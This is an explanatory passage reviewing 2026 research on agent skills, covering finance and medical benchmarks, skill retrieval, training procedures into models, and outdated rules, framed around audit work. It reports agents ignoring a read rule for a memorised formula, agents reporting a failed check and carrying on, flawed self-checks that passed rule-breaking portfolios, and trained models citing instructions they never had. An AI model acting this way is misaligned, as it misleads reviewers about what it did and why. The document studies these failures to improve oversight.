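Skills often combine instructions with software. Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge or Calculator?*, tested the two separately on portfolio management, risk and company analysis. Their agents ran in a ReAct-style loop with at most 12 turns. The table gives average scores out of 100 for eight models.

| Task | Neither | Documents only | Tools only | Full skill package |
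|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 36.6 | 42.2 | 56.1 | 52.8 |
| Identifying risks | 2.3 | 38.2 | 2.9 | 33.2 |
| Stress-testing a portfolio | 1.7 | 8.6 | 46.9 | 28.1 |

Most of the benefit came from the software. The documents added 5.6 points overall, about two fifths of which came from the risk-identification tasks. The document for those tasks listed the four labels that the scoring program accepted, so part of what agents learned from it was the right vocabulary. When the researchers corrected this and other scoring faults, the full package's gain on risk identification fell from 37.6 points to 7.9 for the six models without severe technical failures.

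The full package did worse than the tools alone, probably because reading the documents used up some of the 12 turns. The agents also reached the tools differently in the two conditions, which may explain part of the gap. In company analysis, the area closest to auditing, the full package added only 5.4 points. Skills that the agents wrote for themselves added 0.5 points overall and doubled the number of tokens.

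Bek and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 carry out nine stages of portfolio management in sequence. The agent misread the client's investment limits at the first stage and lost several of them. Its later checks compared the portfolios with the misread limits and found nothing wrong, but all 33 portfolios broke the client's actual limits. The study covered only one model and one client, but it suggests that skill writers should base the final check on the original document, such as the bank statement, because the agent's notes may repeat its mistake.

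### Opening and following the right procedure

In *MedSkill-E²*, Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use a skill they have. They ran nine models in two harnesses on 154 medical tasks, such as calculating clinical scores and screening research papers.

| Condition | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No skill | 19.4 |
| Skill available | 38.4 |
| Skill available, with a general reminder to use skills | 46.7 |
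| Instruction to read this skill and apply it | 82.3 |

The researchers kept 113 of the tasks because an agent failed them when the skill was merely available and succeeded when told to apply it, so the gap between the second and last rows isn't typical of medical work. The result shows that the problem exists and can be large, but not how common it is.

Agents in Claude Code opened the skill in only 12% of runs, compared with 65% in Codex. Agents that opened it didn't always follow it. One model read the skill's rule for a calculation from blood chemistry, described the rule as "unambiguous", and then used a different formula that it had memorised. The quality-control agents behaved similarly when they reported a failed check and carried on.

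Hua and colleagues had a model compare successful and failed runs on the same task and use the comparison to rewrite the skill. On 87 new tasks of the same kinds, GLM-5.2's accuracy rose from 41% to 97% without any instruction to use the skill. Rewriting only the skill's short description produced 85% of that gain, largely because the agent then opened the skill every time.

Choosing gets harder as the library grows. Liu and colleagues ran 84 SkillsBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 under increasingly realistic conditions.

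| What the agent had | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| The right skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4 |
| The right skills, free to choose | 51.2 |
| The right skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5 |
| A search of 34,000 skills that included the right ones | 40.1 |
| The same search without the right ones | 38.4 |
| No skills | 35.4 |

Most of the benefit disappeared once the agent had to find the skill itself. Two weaker models did slightly worse when they searched general skills than when they had no skills, one by about five runs out of 252 and the other by about two. An audit firm could avoid much of this problem by keeping a small library and naming the skill in each task. The auditor would then choose the skill, which is part of domain strategy.

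Most evidence also comes from agents without memory of earlier work. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a benchmark for testing skills with and without such memory, but so far describes only the design.

### Training the procedure into the model

A model that has learned a procedure doesn't need to find or open a file that describes it. In the usual training method, the model completes tasks with the written procedure in its context, and developers keep the successful runs. They then remove the procedure from those runs and train the model to reproduce its own reasoning and actions.

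*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Qwen3.5 models on household tasks, online shopping and visual puzzles. The smaller model completed 39% of the household tasks, in ALFWorld, when untrained, 68% with the written skill in its context, and 84% after training, without the skill in its context.

The model reached 82.5% when the researchers trained it on 773 successful runs made with the skill, compared with 55% when they trained it on the same number of successful runs made without it. Practice alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and the written procedure seems to have improved what the model learned.

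But the trained models also learned to cite the missing skill. In 12% to 46% of test runs, depending on the model and task, they referred to instructions that weren't in the context. In one run, the model wrote "According to the skills" to justify where it searched, although it had no skills. An audit agent trained this way might cite a section of the firm's manual that it had never opened, and a reviewer might take the citation as evidence that the agent had read it.

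Telling the model not to mention the skill while it produced the training runs raised the share of runs that mentioned it from 39% to 52%, partly because the model now mentioned the instruction itself.

The researchers instead built a detector for these sentences. For each token y, it compares the probability that the original model assigns with and without the skill in its context:

Δ = log q(y | with skill) − log q(y | without skill)

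If a token has a probability of 0.40 with the skill and 0.01 without it, Δ is about 3.7. A high Δ isn't enough for detection, because the skill also makes legitimate plans more likely, such as "I should check the container". The detector therefore also uses the model's internal representation of the sentence's meaning to distinguish these plans from sentences that cite the skill as a source, such as "according to the skill, I should check the container".

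Excluding the detected sentences from the training calculation reduced false references by 72.5% to 94.6% without significantly reducing success. Further reinforcement learning on the uncorrected models left most of them in place, because the reward depended only on completing the task.

The correction makes the agent's work harder to review, because the model still follows the learned procedure but no longer gives any sign of where the procedure came from. A firm can also read and edit a skill file in minutes, while changing a trained-in rule requires more training. These experiments didn't include professional work, so it is unknown whether an audit procedure would transfer as well.

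### Wrong, outdated and unwritten procedures

An agent that follows instructions well will also follow bad ones. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) compared correct and incorrect rules on 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The agent succeeded 23% of the time with no rule, 40% with a correct rule and 20% with an incorrect one. The three-point drop may be due to chance, but the incorrect rule clearly didn't help as much as the correct one.

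A correct procedure can also become outdated. A skill written in 2025 for combining federal offences would describe rules that the Sentencing Commission has since voted to simplify. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that systems rarely have an explicit way to retire outdated procedures. An audit firm would need to give each skill an owner and a review date, as it would its manual.

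Some expertise may be hard to write down. An experienced auditor might sense that a manager's explanation is too neat without being able to list the signs. Publicly available skills are only weak evidence of this. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (Xu, Li and Tang, 2026) examined 557 public healthcare skills and found that they concentrated on patient-facing workflows and monitoring, not diagnosis and treatment. This may be because clinical judgment is harder to write down, but skill writers may also avoid it because of the legal risk, or hospitals may keep such procedures private.

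A firm could test whether written procedures help an agent by asking experienced auditors to write some for revenue and receivables, then running the same agent on new clients with and without the procedures. If the agent still missed problems that those auditors caught when it had the procedures, the firm could read its trajectories to see whether it had ignored the instructions or the auditors had relied on something they never wrote down.
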